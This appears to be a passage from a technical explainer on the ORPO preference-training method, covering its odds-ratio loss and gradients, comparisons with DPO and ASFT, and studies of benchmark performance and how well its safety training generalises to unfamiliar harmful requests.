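$$P(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $P$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3125, the whole answer has probability 0.125, and $P$ is its cube root, 0.5.

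The odds of an answer, and the odds ratio between the chosen and rejected answers, are

$$\mathrm{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{OR} = \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The full loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \underbrace{-\log P(y_w \mid x)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\big(-\log \sigma(\log \mathrm{OR})\big)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}}$$

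The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second term simplifies to $\log(1 + 1/\mathrm{OR})$. It equals 0.69 when the two answers have the same odds and approaches zero as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. The developer sets $\lambda$, the weight on this second term.

Hong and colleagues explain odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to produce the answer than not to produce it. That would be true if $P$ were the probability of the whole answer, but $P$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A 100-token answer with $P = 0.5$ has odds of 1, but the model's chance of writing exactly that answer is $0.5^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the averaged quantity is no longer strictly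 a probability. Still, the odds are only useful because of the averaging. The probability $\pi$ of a whole answer is so small that $1 - \pi$ is practically 1, so its odds would be almost identical to $\pi$.

Averaging also reduces the influence of length. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the tokens, so a long answer can contribute a large gap just by being long. In *RAINBOW PO*, a study of which changes to DPO help, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) found that dividing by length consistently made the trained model's answers shorter.

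### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how strongly a step pushes each answer up or down. Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the two answers' values of $P$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-1/(1+e^z)$, which for $z = \log \mathrm{OR}$ is $-1/(1+\mathrm{OR})$. The gradient of the log-odds is

$$\nabla \log \frac{P}{1-P} = \nabla \log P + \frac{P}{1-P}\nabla \log P = \frac{\nabla \log P}{1-P}$$

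Putting the two together gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\,\delta \left(\frac{\nabla \log P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right), \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}$$

The first version of Hong and colleagues' paper, from March 2024, omits the leading minus sign from the gradient formula, and the sign is still missing from the version published that November. Gradient descent using the formula as written would lower the odds ratio. The loss itself has the right sign, so software that computes gradients from it automatically is unaffected. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the gradient with the correct sign.

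The factor $\delta$ is close to 1 when the rejected answer has much higher odds and close to 0 when the chosen one does. The penalty therefore acts mainly on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly or barely gets right.

The other factor, $1/(1-P)$, rises with $P$, from 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ to 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. The March version also got this wrong, describing the factor as amplifying the gradient when $P$ is low, and the published version corrects it. But $\delta$ shrinks as $P_w$ rises, and whenever $P_l$ is below 0.5 it shrinks enough to weaken the penalty's full push towards the chosen answer, although both versions conclude that the factor speeds up learning of that answer as it becomes more likely. If $P_l$ is 0.4, for example, the push has a weight of 0.95 when $P_w$ is 0.1, 0.80 at 0.5 and 0.69 at 0.9.

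Now suppose that the policy gives the Ramaphosa answer $P_w = 0.5$ and the Zuma answer $P_l = 0.4$, and that $\lambda$ is 0.1.

- The odds are $0.5/0.5 = 1$ and $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$, so the odds ratio is 1.5.
- The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}$ is $\log(1 + 1/1.5) \approx 0.51$.
- The SFT loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, and the total is $0.69 + 0.1 \times 0.51 \approx 0.74$.
- $\delta$ is $1/2.5 = 0.4$.
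- The push towards the Ramaphosa answer has weight $1 + 0.1 \times 0.4/0.5 = 1.08$, of which the SFT term supplies 1.
- The push away from the Zuma answer has weight $0.1 \times 0.4/0.6 \approx 0.07$.

At this setting, ORPO is mostly imitation with a mild penalty. A larger $\lambda$ changes the balance:

| $\lambda$ | Total loss | Push towards the chosen answer | Push away from the rejected answer |
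|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.67 |

Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2. In a separate comparison on Mistral, $\lambda = 1$ improved results on open-ended questions but worsened them on questions with one right answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried four values between 0.1 and 1 on Llama 3.1 8B and got their best single-stage results with 1. The original models' training can therefore fairly be described as mostly imitation, but that description doesn't fit every ORPO run.

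The weights in the table apply to whole answers, and each answer's tokens share its weight equally. If the Ramaphosa answer has 40 tokens and the Zuma answer has 4, then at $\lambda = 0.1$ each Ramaphosa token gets an upward push of about 0.027 and each Zuma token a downward push of about 0.017. A short rejected answer therefore gets a stronger penalty per token than one would expect from the totals.

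### Why odds instead of probabilities?

A simpler penalty would use the probability ratio, as in $-\log\sigma(\log(P_w/P_l))$. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected answers too strongly. They drew 50,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratio varied much more widely than the log probability ratio. With the odds ratio, a smaller change in the probabilities is therefore enough to reach a given loss.

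For example, suppose $P_w = 0.5$ and training continues until the ratio inside the loss reaches 9, where the penalty is about 0.1. $P_l$ then has to fall to 0.1 if the loss uses the odds ratio, or to 0.056 if it uses the probability ratio.

The odds version pushes the model away from the rejected answer harder than the probability version at first, but eases off sooner as $P_l$ falls. At $P_l = 0.4$, the weights on this push, before multiplying by $\lambda$, are 0.67 for the odds version and 0.44 for the probability version. At $P_l = 0.1$, they are 0.11 and 0.17.

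Hong and colleagues think this matters because ORPO starts from a pretrained model, which still has to learn to write the right kind of text. The rejected answer contains many of the ordinary words and phrases the model needs, so lowering their probability too far could damage its writing in general.

The ORPO paper also compares the probability-ratio and odds-ratio penalties on UltraFeedback, using the same training settings for both. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected answers quickly fell below −4, a probability of about 0.018 per token. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. But the settings were not tuned separately for each penalty, and a smaller $\lambda$ might have prevented the rapid fall with the probability ratio too.

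The random draws also exaggerate the difference. Half of them are above 0.5, where odds and probabilities differ most. In the OPT-350M pilot, log-probabilities were roughly between −2.5 and −2.2, so $P$ was about 0.1. At $P_w = 0.1$, reaching a ratio of 9 requires nearly the same $P_l$ in both cases, 0.0122 with odds and 0.0111 with probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues give a helpful way to see what the odds add. When the two answers have similar likelihoods, ORPO's penalty is close to

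$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{1-P_l}\,\big(\log P_w - \log P_l\big)\right)$$

This approximation is DPO with averaged log-probabilities, no reference model and a $\beta$ of $1/(1-P_l)$ that varies from pair to pair. In the worked example it gives 0.524, while the exact value is 0.511. The value of $\beta$ is 1.1 when $P_l$ is 0.1, 1.7 when it is 0.4 and 5 when it is 0.8. Using odds therefore makes the comparison more sensitive when $P_l$ is high, and makes little difference otherwise.

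Gorbatovski and colleagues compared methods that use odds with methods that measure probability against a reference model, tuning each separately. Neither kind gave consistently better results. But they trained every model with SFT first, so they did not test Hong and colleagues' claim that odds are better when imitation and preference learning happen together.

### Training without a reference model

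Hong and colleagues measured the savings by training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch (one pass through the data) with two A100 GPUs. ORPO took 5.5 hours and DPO took 12.6, not counting DPO's separate SFT stage. Each GPU could also process four pairs at a time with ORPO, but only one with DPO. Storing the reference model's probabilities in advance would probably narrow this gap. Total training time also depends on the number of epochs, and in their other experiments the researchers trained ORPO models for up to ten epochs and DPO models for three.

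A high $\beta$ keeps a DPO policy close to its starting model, but ORPO has no parameter that does this. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a similar parameter to ORPO and found that even high values did not bring the KL divergence from the starting model close to zero. The parameter only limits the size of the updates, and ORPO's SFT term trains the policy towards the responses the judge chose rather than towards the starting model.

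ORPO has no reference model, so it also lacks a baseline for each answer. DPO measures how far each answer's probability has moved since training began, so every pair starts with the same loss, 0.69, and the same weight. ORPO compares the likelihoods themselves. Suppose a correct answer full of names and dates starts with $P_w = 0.3$, while a fluent but wrong one starts with $P_l = 0.6$. The penalty starts at 1.50, and $\delta$ at 0.78. If the fluent answer were the correct one, the penalty would start at 0.25 and $\delta$ at 0.22. How much a pair contributes to the penalty therefore depends partly on how predictable its wording is, which may have little to do with quality.

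There is some evidence that a reference model helps when the policy has had little SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data before preference training. With only 1–5% of that data, DPO and another method with a reference model did better than ORPO's penalty and the other methods without one. With about 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full performance. They removed ORPO's own SFT term for these runs, so the result applies more to the penalty than to standard ORPO.

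Zhao and colleagues used their comparisons to develop a method that keeps a modified reference policy and has no SFT term. They started from a version of Llama 3 already trained to follow instructions, so SFT had less to add than in ORPO's usual setting.

ORPO models may also give less varied answers. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar they were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after DPO for Phi-2, and 0.90 and 0.89 for Llama-2. The researchers conclude that ORPO concentrates more probability on the tokens it favours. The experiment does not separate the effect of the SFT term from that of the missing reference model.

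### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Preference training methods such as DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, an effect called *likelihood displacement*. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 2, the gap grows by 3. The gap grows by the same amount, and the loss is the same, if the chosen answer's falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 5. In the second case, the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. A policy trained on the South African pair could become less likely to name Zuma or Ramaphosa and more likely to name somebody else.

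ORPO's penalty has the same weakness, since it depends only on the odds ratio. The SFT term counteracts this because it increases when the chosen answer becomes less likely. For example, if $P_w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while $P_l$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the odds ratio rises from 1.5 to about 3.9. The penalty falls by 0.28, but the SFT loss rises by 0.51, so the total loss goes up unless $\lambda$ is above about 1.8.

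The SFT term also sets a limit on how far the chosen answer can fall. Neither part of the loss can be negative, so the SFT loss can never exceed the total. If training does not raise the total loss above its starting value, $L_0$, then

$$-\log P_w \le L_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P_w \ge e^{-L_0}$$

In the worked example, $P_w$ therefore cannot fall from 0.5 to below 0.475 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, or below 0.30 when $\lambda$ is 1, whereas DPO's loss sets no such limit. For a whole dataset, the limit applies to the average of $\log P_w$, so $P_w$ for an individual chosen answer can fall further. The limit does not apply to new prompts.

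Hong and colleagues' experiments fit this picture. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of chosen answers | Probability of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rises | Does not fall |
| 0.5 | Rises | Falls |
| 1.0 | Falls | Falls further |

Displacement did occur at $\lambda = 1$, even though the weights given earlier show ORPO pushing the chosen answer upwards at every setting. The fall in the chosen answer's probability must come from interference, because the two answers share model parameters and pushing one down can also lower the other.

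A simplified calculation shows how strong this interference has to be. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log P_w$ and $\log P_l$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the weights of the pushes towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. After one small step of gradient descent on a single pair, the changes are proportional to

$$\Delta \log P_w \propto a\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - b\, g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log P_l \propto a\, g_w \cdot g_l - b\,\lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

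The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much a change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. It tends to be large when the answers share much of their wording. The chosen answer becomes less likely if the dot product exceeds $a/b$ times $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$.

In DPO, which uses whole-answer log-probabilities, the two pushes have equal weights, so this threshold is 1. In the worked example, the ORPO threshold is 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 16 when it is 0.1. So displacement requires much more interference in ORPO, especially at a low $\lambda$. The example is simpler than real training, where updates from other pairs also affect both answers.

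The second expression explains why the rejected answers did not fall at $\lambda = 0.1$. In the worked example, the Zuma answer becomes more likely if the dot product exceeds about 6% of $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, and most pairs of answers to the same question probably overlap by more than that. At $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is 37%. In plain SFT, $b$ is zero, so any positive overlap makes the rejected answer more likely, as happened in the OPT-350M pilot.

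A low $\lambda$ thus protects the chosen answer's probability, but the rejected answer may stay as likely as before or become more likely. Training still widens the gap between them, but a developer who wants to make a harmful answer rare should check its probability as well as the odds ratio.

### The relation to ASFT

Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), another single-stage method from 2024, also uses odds but scores the two answers separately. Its preference term is $-\log\sigma(\log \mathrm{odds}(y_w)) - \log\sigma(-\log \mathrm{odds}(y_l))$. Since $\sigma(\log \frac{P}{1-P}) = P$, this reduces to

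$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT\text{-}pref}} = -\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l)$$

The first part is ordinary imitation, and the second is an unlikelihood penalty on the rejected answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's penalty is the same expression plus one more term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT\text{-}pref}} + \log\big(P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big)$$

The number inside the last logarithm is at most 1, so the logarithm is never positive and ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's. In the worked example, ASFT's preference term is 1.20 and the extra term is −0.69, which sum to 0.51 again. Gorbatovski and colleagues state the bound for cases where $P_w + P_l$ is at most 1, but it holds for any two values between 0 and 1. This is useful because averaged likelihoods can easily add up to more than 1.

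The extra term makes ORPO compare the two answers. For example, once $P_w$ has risen to 0.9 and $P_l$ has fallen to 0.1, ORPO's penalty pushes on the chosen and rejected answers with weights of only 0.12 and 0.01, before multiplying by $\lambda$, while ASFT's weights are still 1 and 0.11. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that methods like ASFT waste some of a model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly. In their experiments, methods that compare answers generally did better than methods that score them separately, although the difference was small or absent on the easiest and hardest tasks.

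ORPO's penalty already contains some imitation, since $-\log P_w$ is one of the terms in the equation, so Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the separate SFT term was unnecessary. They ran SFT as its own stage, then trained on $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}$ alone, and got better results than with standard ORPO.

But the imitation inside the penalty is weaker than the SFT term because it fades as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows. Without the SFT term, the loss again depends only on that gap, so nothing limits how far the chosen answer's likelihood can fall. Two-stage ORPO should therefore be more prone to likelihood displacement than the original, though this is an inference from the loss, not an experimental result. It also loses the convenience of training in a single stage.

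### Scaling the odds with β

Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a parameter to the penalty that works much like DPO's $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \log \mathrm{OR})$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the original penalty. In the gradient, $\beta/(1 + \mathrm{OR}^{\beta})$ replaces $\delta$, so $\beta$ controls how quickly the push fades as the chosen answer pulls ahead:

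| $\beta$ | Push factor at OR = 1.5 | Push factor at OR = 9 | Push factor at OR = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

A high $\beta$ concentrates training on pairs that are still close or in the wrong order, while a low $\beta$ keeps widening the gap on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Changing $\lambda$ cannot shift this emphasis, because it scales every pair's penalty by the same factor.

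Gorbatovski and colleagues compared tuned values of $\beta$ with a fixed value of 1 on two tasks, and tuning improved ORPO's results on both. The best value was below 1 for every model and task they tried, ranging from 0.7 for Mistral 7B to 0.001 for Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics. All these runs used the two-stage version, so the same values may not suit standard ORPO.

Some software uses "beta" for the weight that Hong and colleagues call $\lambda$, which can cause confusion. Setting beta to 0.1 there reproduces the mild penalty of the original Mistral models and leaves the scaling of the odds at 1.

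## How well does ORPO perform, and does the result hold on unfamiliar prompts?

Single-stage ORPO clearly improves on imitation alone, but it scored well below DPO in the most carefully tuned comparison. A two-stage version without the imitation term matched DPO. On harmful requests unlike those in training, ORPO models complied more often than DPO models, though it isn't clear how much of this is due to ORPO itself rather than the settings.

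### The original results

Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge, and on a newer version in which GPT-4-turbo compares their answers with GPT-4's.

| Model | Training | Win rate against older GPT-3 model | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
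| Phi-2 | SFT, then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2 | ORPO, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | Meta's chat version (RLHF) | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | Meta's chat version (RLHF) | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | ORPO, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr-β (SFT, then DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$, cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

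The Zephyr row is the best comparison with DPO here, because a separate team built that model and had good reason to tune it well. The standard errors are about one percentage point, so Zephyr and the better ORPO model are roughly tied. ORPO achieved this without Zephyr's separate SFT stage on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations.

ORPO's large lead on Phi-2 is less convincing. Hong and colleagues trained their own DPO baseline with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and a learning rate (the size of each update) of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The evaluation loss usually started rising by the third epoch, and the same recipe on Llama-2 produced a model whose outputs they could not evaluate. They take this as a point in ORPO's favour, but poor DPO settings could explain it just as well. Gorbatovski and colleagues later got their best DPO results on a similar-sized Llama model with one-fifth of that learning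 rate and a $\beta$ of 0.003.

The comparison with Meta's chat models has a different problem. The ORPO models had trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and a model from the GPT-4 family then judged them.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives answers in multi-turn conversations a mark out of ten, the two Mistral models scored 7.23 and 7.32. Hong and colleagues describe this as comparable to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, even though the training data had no multi-turn conversations. The models were weak at coding and mathematics, which the researchers attribute to a lack of such examples in UltraFeedback. Cleaner data also raised the share of instructions followed on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as word limits, from 61.6% to 66.2%.

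Hong and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on three small OPT models, with a reward model as judge. ORPO beat SFT in 69–84% of comparisons and PPO in 66–86%. The PPO models were at a disadvantage, because they had trained on scores from a smaller reward model than the one used for the final test. Against DPO, the result depended on size:

| Model size | ORPO's win rate against DPO, HH-RLHF | ORPO's win rate against DPO, UltraFeedback |
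|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that ORPO improves relative to DPO as models get larger. Three data points, all from models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, are weak evidence of a trend, and the DPO runs again used a single untuned $\beta$.

### Is one stage enough?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the single-stage claim directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways, tuning the settings for each. The SFT stage used the chosen answers from the same preference pairs, so the two-stage models had no extra data. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. They also used ArenaHard, a set of harder prompts.

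| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

ORPO, which uses a single training stage, scores more than twice as high as plain SFT. It still scores almost nine points below DPO, a gap about ten times the standard error.

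The third row shows why. Adding an SFT stage before ORPO didn't help at all while the imitation term stayed in the loss, which suggests that having to learn the task and the preferences at once was not the only reason single-stage ORPO fell short. Performance rose only when the researchers removed that term. After SFT, the term probably keeps pulling the policy towards answers it has already learned to imitate, many of them from fairly weak models, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

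Without the term, ORPO and DPO perform about equally well. ORPO scores slightly higher on the length-controlled measure, by less than the standard error, and DPO scores higher on the other two.

A wider search over single-stage settings might have narrowed the gap. The best values, $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, were each the highest the researchers tried, and two epochs worked better than one. But $\lambda = 1$ harmed Mistral's performance on questions with one right answer, so a higher $\lambda$ could do harm that AlpacaEval doesn't measure.

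In a second set-up, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat, then tuned $\beta$, the scaling of the log-odds, for every method. Training with ORPO's preference term gave a length-controlled win rate of 28.25% on AlpacaEval, compared with 28.2% for identity preference optimisation and 27.7% for SimPO, both close relatives of DPO. On ArenaHard, ORPO scored 20.9% and DPO 19.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score by about 3.5 points. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised ORPO's score by seven points to 90.2%, compared with 91.2% for DPO.

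So most of the differences between these methods in earlier papers probably came from tuning. The two-stage version of ORPO is a reasonable substitute for DPO, but its only clear advantage is that it needs no reference model. The extra SFT stage can be short, since training on 10% of UltraChat, about 21,000 examples, gave nearly the full benefit.

### Harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind

AlpacaEval prompts are fairly ordinary requests, but safety training has to work on requests that nobody thought to include in the data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared ORPO with other methods on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

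The researchers started with LLaMA-7B, Meta's original model from 2023, and fine-tuned it on general instructions with no safety data. From this SFT model, they trained separate models with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers marked good or bad, and measures them against a reference model as DPO does. The training data combined 9,686 examples of general instructions with 10,796 from PKU-SafeRLHF, each of which paired a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. The researchers also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and PPO's reward model selects one, with no further training of the policy.

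The familiar harmful requests were 2,465 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the unfamiliar ones were 700 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. Llama-3.1-70B compared each answer with a reference answer and marked whether the answer contained harmful content. The researchers repeated part of the study on Qwen2, a newer model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at temperature 1.0.

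| Method | LLaMA, familiar | LLaMA, BeaverTails | LLaMA, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, familiar | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 | 17.4 | 60.3 | 83.4 |
| Best of 16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 | – | – | – |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |

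(For SFT on Qwen2, the published table has 0.4% in the BeaverTails cell and 60.3% as a refusal rate for harmless prompts. The safety scores elsewhere in the paper make sense only if these two numbers are the wrong way round, so they are swapped back here.)

ORPO reduced harmful answers compared with the SFT model, and halved them on DataAdvisor. But the ORPO-trained LLaMA model's failure rate was 8.5% on familiar requests and above 40% on new ones, so a developer who tested only familiar requests would have underestimated it. Both the DPO and ORPO models refused about 2% of harmless prompts or fewer, so DPO's low failure rates on LLaMA did not come from refusing everything.

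Differences in factual accuracy were much smaller. On familiar instructions, the judge rated 77.6% of the ORPO model's answers and 76.5% of the DPO model's at least as accurate as the reference. On AlpacaEval, ORPO scored 62.1% and DPO 66.2%, and on a set of harder, multi-step instructions, ORPO scored 81.1% and DPO 85.0%. On Reddit summaries, where a separate classifier was used to detect unsupported claims, both scored about 81%. The judge's definition of factuality included completeness, and the DPO model wrote longer answers, so length may explain some of its small lead.

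Three expert annotators checked the judge on 1,920 pairs of answers. They agreed with it on 98.4% of verdicts about harmful content, 77.6% about factuality and 63.2% about conciseness. The answers came from four stronger chat models, including the judge itself, and not from the models in the experiment. If those chat models refused nearly every harmful request, agreement on safety would have been easy to reach. A second check is more reassuring because it included answers from the SFT models, which were often harmful. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged answers from the SFT and DPO models, and agreement on safety between pairs of judges was at least 97.5%.

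The study also covers only one size of each model. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't capture variation between training runs. Janiak and colleagues concede that safety datasets span many topics, which makes it hard to say exactly how unfamiliar a test set is.

### Does the imitation term explain the difference?

Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalised poorly because of the SFT term in its loss. They appear to have set $\lambda$ ($\beta$ in their table) to 0.5. With the probabilities from the earlier worked example, that gives a push of 1.4 towards the chosen answer and only 0.33 away from the rejected one, whereas DPO pushes equally in both directions. For a harmful request, the rejected answer is the one that complies, so a plausible mechanism is that ORPO teaches the policy to reproduce the refusals in the dataset more than it teaches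 it to avoid complying.

But the other rows of the table don't fully fit this explanation. Neither KTO nor DPO has an imitation term, yet KTO's failure rate on LLaMA rose from 4% to 29% and 34%, and DPO on Qwen2 answered about 42% of unfamiliar harmful requests, up from 7%. So leaving out the imitation term doesn't guarantee good generalisation. The term may still be part of why ORPO was the worst of the three on every harmful test set for both models.

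The learning rates are a serious rival explanation:

| Study | Method and starting point | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | ORPO from a pretrained model | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | ORPO from a pretrained model, best setting | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Full ORPO loss after SFT, best setting | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | ORPO's preference term after SFT, best setting | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
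| Janiak and colleagues | Full ORPO loss after SFT | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Janiak and colleagues | DPO after SFT | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Janiak and colleagues started ORPO from a model that had already been through SFT, but they used a learning rate suited to a pretrained model, eight times their rate for DPO. All the methods ran for five epochs, so the number of epochs can't explain the ranking by itself, but five epochs of large updates on about 20,000 examples give the policy more opportunity to memorise them. Janiak and colleagues also applied the full ORPO loss after a separate SFT stage, which was the worst-performing ORPO variant in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study. The results may therefore understate how well standard ORPO performs.

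LLaMA-7B's age is a weaker explanation for ORPO's poor results, because ORPO also did worse than DPO on Qwen2. The size of the gap clearly depends on the model, though. On DataAdvisor it shrank from 43 points with LLaMA-7B to 18 with Qwen2, and on BeaverTails from 31 to 5.

Two more runs would help settle the question. One would train with ORPO's preference term but without the imitation term, at a lower learning rate. The other would use plain SFT on the safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. The SFT model in the table never saw those answers, so the study can't show how well imitating refusals generalises when imitation is the only term in the loss.

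### When the subject or style changes

Other evidence comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with ORPO and four other preference methods on one domain and tested them on another. In the summarisation task, the human preferences concerned summaries of Reddit posts and the new domain was news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one. These are the win rates for Llama:

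| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| ORPO in one stage | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| DPO without SFT | 85.2% | 38.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues stress the gap between the two columns. They conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the training domain, while GRPO, with a gap of under four points, holds up better. But the gap alone can be misleading. DPO's gap is 32 points because it did far better than GRPO on Reddit, while the two did about equally well on news. ORPO after SFT has a smaller gap than DPO after SFT but did much worse in both domains.

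For a developer who has only a pretrained model and one set of pairs, the best comparison is between the two single-stage rows, where ORPO beat DPO on news by nine points. Adding an SFT stage before the full ORPO loss made the Llama model worse, which is consistent with Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding, but it raised OLMo's win rate on news from 40.7% to 54.0%.

ORPO did poorly on the other two tasks. In one, the researchers trained on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested on questions about cooking. On Llama, SFT followed by ORPO won 58.3% of comparisons on cooking questions, less than the untrained model's 61.4%. In the safety task, the training data covered cybercrime and the test covered violence and physical harm. OpenAI's moderation tool checked whether answers were safe. These are the results for OLMo without a separate SFT stage:

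| Training on cybercrime data | Safe answers, cybercrime | Safe answers, violence |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| ORPO | 47.0% | 42.7% |
| DPO | 55.2% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 74.5% | 76.5% |

Training with ORPO made the model safer on cybercrime but slightly less safe on violence. This result, from standard single-stage ORPO on a recent model, supports Janiak and colleagues' ranking. But on Llama, SFT followed by ORPO raised the share of safe answers about violence from 33% to 47%.

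ORPO's win rate on news rose sharply, to 82.4% on Llama, when the researchers added synthetic data from the new domain. For each prompt, they used a larger model's answer as the chosen one and the dataset's original answer as the rejected one, without having a judge compare them. A tenth of the data worked just as well, with a win rate of 82.6%.

This experiment includes plain SFT on the same chosen answers, a control that ORPO studies often lack. SFT alone reached 83.4% on news and 76.0% on cooking questions, where ORPO reached 76.2%. ORPO's use of the rejected answers therefore added essentially nothing. Sharma and colleagues had found much the same with DPO when the judge had also written the SFT answers.

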